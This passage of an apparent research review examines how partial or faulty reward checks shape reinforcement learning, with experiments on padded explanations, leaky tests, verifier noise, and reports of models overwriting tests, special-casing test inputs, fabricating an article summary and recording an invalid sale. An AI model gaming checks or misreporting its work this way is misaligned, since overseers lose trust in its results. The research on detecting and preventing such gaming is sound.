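The relation can also make majority-vote training more stable. In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model answers a question and a rephrased version of it many times, and the majority answer to each version serves as the label for the other. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored higher than with ordinary majority voting on three of four mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K (93.7% versus 89.8%), and slightly lower on the fourth, AIME 2024. Rephrasing makes collapse harder, but a model that answered 0 to everything would still earn full reward. Zhang and colleagues note that the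 labels still come from the model being trained. In another variant, they take the labels from a copy of the model that changes more slowly.

How a developer combines the checks matters too. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for making the same choice when the options appear in a different order, and adds this to a reward for correctness. When there are two orders, ignoring small adjustments for length and format, the reward is

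r = (1 if correct, −1 if wrong) + λ · (1 if the choices match, −1 if they don't).

If the reward is the sum of ±1 for correctness and ±λ for consistency, a wrong but consistent choice earns −1 + λ, and a correct but inconsistent one earns 1 − λ. The correct choice earns more only if λ is below 1. A sum gives credit for satisfying only the easier part, whereas a check that requires both parts does not.

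When consistency is the only reward, a model can earn it by simply repeating its earlier answer. In an experiment from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a search procedure rewrote a model's instructions to maximize agreement with an earlier answer to a multiple-choice question. The highest-scoring instructions told the model to repeat the earlier answer and ignore any request to review it. They scored 0.86 on agreement but only 0.40 on the true objective. Because the search changed only the instructions and its setup included a suggestion to hack the reward, the result shows that the reward permits this behavior, but not how often training would find it.

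The relation between "yes" and "no" comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method searches a model's internal activity for a signal that represents truth, without using any labels. Write p(yes) and p(no) for the probabilities that the signal assigns to the two answers being true. Training minimizes

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

along with a second term that favors confident verdicts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy this relation, not just knowledge. In their experiments, the method often found whichever feature was most prominent. Asking the same thing about more questions wouldn't help, because the city rule in the table gives opposite verdicts every time.

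In *NormWorlds-CF*, Xinqi Zhang (2026) trained models to describe relations instead of rewarding them for satisfying one. In one puzzle, a rule forbids apprentices from entering an archive, and a stronger rule permits entry in an emergency. Removing the emergency changes the verdict, while adding an irrelevant fact doesn't. The model must state the kind of edit and what it changed, and a program compares its answer with the correct solution. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results under three exact rewards on 240 new pairs of puzzles, averaged over three runs.

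| Share of pairs where the model was right about | Reward mainly for a fully correct description | Reward mainly for the change in verdict | Partial credit for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the edit was a relevant one | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| How the verdict changed | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Every change | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |

With the reward for the change in verdict, the model learned to report relevant edits too often, which helped when the verdict had changed but caused errors when the edit was irrelevant. The reward for a fully correct description avoided this, but in about 44% of the groups of answers sampled in training, every answer earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Partial credit reduced that share to 11% but hardly increased the number of complete descriptions. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, partial credit did not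 help the model identify the kind of edit on unfamiliar types of puzzle. It was right 25.8% of the time, and guessing among the four kinds would give 25%.

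## What models learn when rewarded by a partial check

Helff and colleagues detected shortcuts with a second check that was also partial, because some wrong rules could still pass after the renaming. Arunkumar V trained models in a setting small enough for a complete check. During training, a program computed the true score of every answer, but a degraded version of that program determined the model's reward.

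### Training with the true reward in view

The task uses the authorization policies described earlier. The model has to explain why a policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the target domain and the record of earlier violations.

A set of features is *sufficient* if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is a *minimal* sufficient reason if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so the program can test them all. Another fixed program extracts the features that the model's explanation cites, and the true reward combines two measures:

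- Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall R is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason it covers best.

The true reward is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. For example, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was about 0.55.

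Before training, Arunkumar V compared each degraded reward with the true one on pairs of prepared explanations. The *selection error* is the share of pairs in which the degraded reward scores the worse explanation higher, and a tie counts as half an error. Choosing at random would give 0.5.

After training on example explanations, Qwen3-4B scored 0.731 on policies kept out of training. Each run started from this trained model and added 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

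| Reward used in training | How it differs from the true reward | Selection error | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | It doesn't | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Measures how far the cited features settle the decision, and ignores superfluous ones | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the explanation names the right decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
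| Extraction noise | Flips whether each feature counts as cited, with probability 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Stale policy | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse features | Treats related features as interchangeable | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | A language model decides which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The sufficiency reward lowered it, even though a fixed program computes that reward too. An explanation that cites every feature is always sufficient, so the model learned to cite features it didn't need. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also got shorter, so a developer who tracked only length would have missed the change. On the held-out policies, the first run scored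 0.940 on the sufficiency check but only 0.667 on the true reward.

The outcome-only reward had the highest selection error but did less damage. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The stale policy did little or no harm because it mostly ranked explanations in the right order. Group-based training depends on how the answers in a group compare, so a reward can be useful even when its absolute scores are wrong.

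In this experiment, a learned reward that covered the whole task did better than an exact one that covered part of it. This contradicts the view that any learned part makes a reward unsafe to optimize. The judge, a language model (Claude Haiku), replaced only the program that reads the explanation. A fixed formula still computed precision and recall from the judge's reading, so the reward still penalized padding. However, the judge was tested in only one run of 150 steps. The two runs with the exact reward differed by 0.067, so a small harm from the judge would not be visible, and a longer run might expose weaknesses that this one didn't.

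Rewards that on average overrated explanations did more damage per unit of selection error than rewards that underrated them. The recall-only reward and the reward with 15% noise had almost the same selection error and did similar damage, but the recall-only reward did it in only 75 informative steps, while the noisy reward took 150. After adjusting for this difference, Arunkumar V estimates that overrating did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as underrating did.

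Arunkumar V repeated the experiment in a second software framework, with eight more configurations and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten comparisons, the model trained on the sufficiency reward ended below the one trained on the exact reward, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. The greater harm from overrating also reappeared, although its estimated size was very uncertain.

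The sufficiency reward did less damage in the new comparisons, between 0.017 and 0.096, than the original average of 0.218. Arunkumar V ruled out the number of trained parameters and their numerical precision as explanations. More initial training on examples raised the damage for Phi-3.5-mini from 0.017 to 0.087, so a model may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the check. The extra training made no clear difference for Qwen3-4B.

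The formula for the true reward also reflects a choice about how much padding matters. On five real access policies, the padded model cited nearly everything relevant (recall 0.965) and had the highest overall score of six models (0.779), though the differences in overall score weren't significant. A developer who looked only at that score would not have seen the padding.

### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

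Unlike padding, which works on every policy, a weak test suite usually accepts different wrong programs on each task. Zhang found that training on weak suites rather than larger ones made little difference. The experiment used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Some models earned a reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, while others had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters), the 250 training tasks, the five random seeds and the 400 training steps.

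Zhang then scored both sets of models on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of suite. Models trained on the larger suites did better by only 0.20 percentage points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand to accept any difference below 1.5 points. The comparison should if anything favor the models trained on the larger suites, since they had trained on similar tests. But training improved both sets by less than three points on the held-out MBPP tasks, so there was little improvement for leaky tests to reduce.

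About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests were false accepts, which amounts to 8.8% of all the programs written in training. (Zhang in one place calls the 8.8% a share of rewarded programs, which doesn't fit the other figures.) False accepts rose from 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, but this small rise could be chance. A review of all 2,821 false accepts found that 48% were incorrect programs. Most of the others failed the larger suite for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

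The training formula strongly reinforces a false accept, a wrong program that passes the check, when no other program passes. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task and only a false accept passes. Its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38, so the only program the update favors is wrong. If a correct program also passes, the two get equal advantages, like the lookup table and the real solution in the earlier example. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false accept.

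These groups were concentrated on a few tasks. Zhang identified the leaky tasks before training by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both suites on them. On tasks where this audit found false accepts, false accepts later made up 45.9% of rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. On the worst tasks, where every passing program in the audit was a false accept, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and failures contained a correct program.

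False accepts didn't spread. Zhang's explanation is that the tests select errors the model already makes, and that training doesn't teach it new ones. Untrained models wrote programs with the same characteristic wrong outputs. The wrong programs also varied, so rewarding one may do little to make the others more likely. On the task with the largest lasting supply of them, all 55 were different, and a search for deliberate hacks found none.

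DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion) also showed the same concentration on leaky tasks. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of groups whose only passing programs were false accepts. This is fairly good evidence that the share didn't grow for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. All of these models are small and the tasks are short, so larger models on longer tasks may find exploits that these couldn't.

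It is also unclear whether leaky tests do more harm on particular kinds of task. On held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, Qwen models trained on leaky tests ended 1.6 points behind the others, but DeepSeek-Coder models trained on leaky tests ended 1.4 points ahead.

### Random and systematic verifier errors

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with a verifier that sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. Suppose this happens with probability p, independently each time the model meets a task. Inversion turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage A. The average advantage is then

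(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A.

With p = 0.2, the average is 60% of its normal size and still points in the right direction. The formula ignores a small penalty for badly formatted answers and the limits the algorithm places on each update, but the results agree with it. Without noise, the model's average score on the validation tasks was 0.890. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, 30% lowered it by about two, and 40% lowered it substantially. The estimates are uncertain, and the data at 20% noise are compatible with a loss of almost three points.

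The effect of random errors also depends on whether they affect individual programs or whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, inverting the results of individual programs lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, whereas inverting whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Errors in individual programs can change the programs' order within a group, while inverting a whole group either preserves that order or exactly reverses it.

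A persistent false accept rewards the same wrong answer every time, so its effect doesn't average out this way. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into an otherwise exact verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. With the correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

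| Systematic error | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Rises later, to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Rises much later |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Rises, then stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

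Models can learn to avoid systematic false rejects. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. But if the verifier rejects every answer on a subject, the model can't avoid the false rejects and gets no signal on that subject.

With false accepts, whether accuracy stalled or collapsed depended on what else the model wrote when it used the rewarded word. Models rewarded for writing "Certainly" put it in front of ordinary arithmetic. Models rewarded for writing "python" wrote code and then made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues average the true advantage of the answers that contain a given phrase. If a phrase was frequent at the start and its answers were worse than average, rewarding it led to collapse. If its answers were better than average, accuracy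 rose and then stalled. Rare phrases that came with bad answers tended to disappear.

The overall error rate couldn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Accepting only those on one side removed some false accepts but made the results worse, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. Arunkumar V argues that selection error is a better predictor because it measures how often the verifier misranks answers. But Egashira and colleagues didn't measure it, and the relation Arunkumar V fitted between selection error and damage differed in size in the replication.

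Using a correct verifier on one step in ten largely prevented stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. The models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

A learned judge also makes systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. These are single runs, but they suggest that the judge in the authorization experiment did well because spotting which features an explanation mentions is much easier than predicting what a program will do.

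### How gaming starts and spreads

An exploit has to appear in a model's answers before training can reward it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies where such exploits come from. The model has to combine a list of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can tamper by replacing the test with one that always passes or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers compare each answer with the original problem, so they know exactly which answers are hacks.

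With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight models learned to game the test, and the others got better at the arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the resistant models on example solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the examples, and it had sometimes tampered with the test when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers followed common practice and kept every example that passed the test, including the tampered ones, which made up only 1.2% of about 15,600 examples. The models almost never tampered right after this stage, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B eventually tampered in over 96% of their answers, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever did. Honest performance got worse as tampering spread.

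The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always overwrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to game without them, changed the target. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained tampering. Models started gaming sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%.

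After training on Countdown-Code, models also gamed ordinary coding problems from benchmarks such as HumanEval. A language-model monitor checked whether their programs copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers.

A learned reward can counteract this gaming. In an experiment on Countdown-Code, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a reward, learned during training, for resembling human-style demonstrations. Models rewarded only by the test quickly exploited it. With the added reward, models gamed the test very little and solved nearly as many problems as models trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. The method depends on most demonstrations showing the desired behavior.

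### Gaming by frontier models

Tests of leading models show how often they game a specification after training, but developers mostly don't publish the rewards they used. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models released up to late 2025 in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model knew that the check required only an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking program, then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

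Every leading model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, partly with RLVR. The second model's gaming rate was higher in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with the large amount of code in the training data. But part of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. Some pairs also differ in other training, including the use of learned reward models. The comparison therefore doesn't show that partial checks caused the whole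 increase.

More reasoning at the time of answering had a smaller effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for three. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with reasoning off as at any other setting.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured gaming by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions if the two disagreed. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions imply 2. The tests reject every correct program, so p, in the notation used earlier, is zero, and any program that passes must violate the instructions.

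GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result had been changed, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected particular test inputs, redefined equality, or counted calls to a function so that the function could return different outputs for the same input.

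The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests, while o3's rate was still 33% with the same prompt. The loosest prompt asked models both to follow the specification and to pass all tests, so some of them may have been trying to obey a contradictory request. That explanation is less plausible for a model that special-cases a test after being clearly told to stop.

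Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. When models could read the tests but not edit them, their honest performance recovered, though they could still special-case the tests. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting models hand the task to a person reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

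### When partial checks were gamed

In the training experiments, gaming spread most clearly when one simple behavior passed the check on many tasks, as the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues would suggest. Such behaviors included padding an explanation, writing "python", overwriting a test file, and listing trains by name in the puzzles of Helff and colleagues. Zhang's wrong programs each passed on one task, and they didn't spread even though they were common from the start. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Egashira and colleagues saw false accepts take over in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, close to the size of Zhang's.

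A model still has to find an exploit, even a widely useful one. Most models in Countdown-Code didn't learn to edit the test until they had seen examples, even though they had permission to edit it. Partial checks also did little harm when they ranked answers in nearly the right order, as with the stale authorization policy. The model didn't game the outcome-only reward in the usual sense either, but only because almost every answer already satisfied it and the model had stopped learning.

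Developers can look for some of these conditions before training by sampling answers from the starting model, as Zhang did, and seeing whether the wrong answers that pass the check have something in common. This won't reveal an exploit that becomes common only later in training, as the shortcuts did in the experiment by Helff and colleagues.
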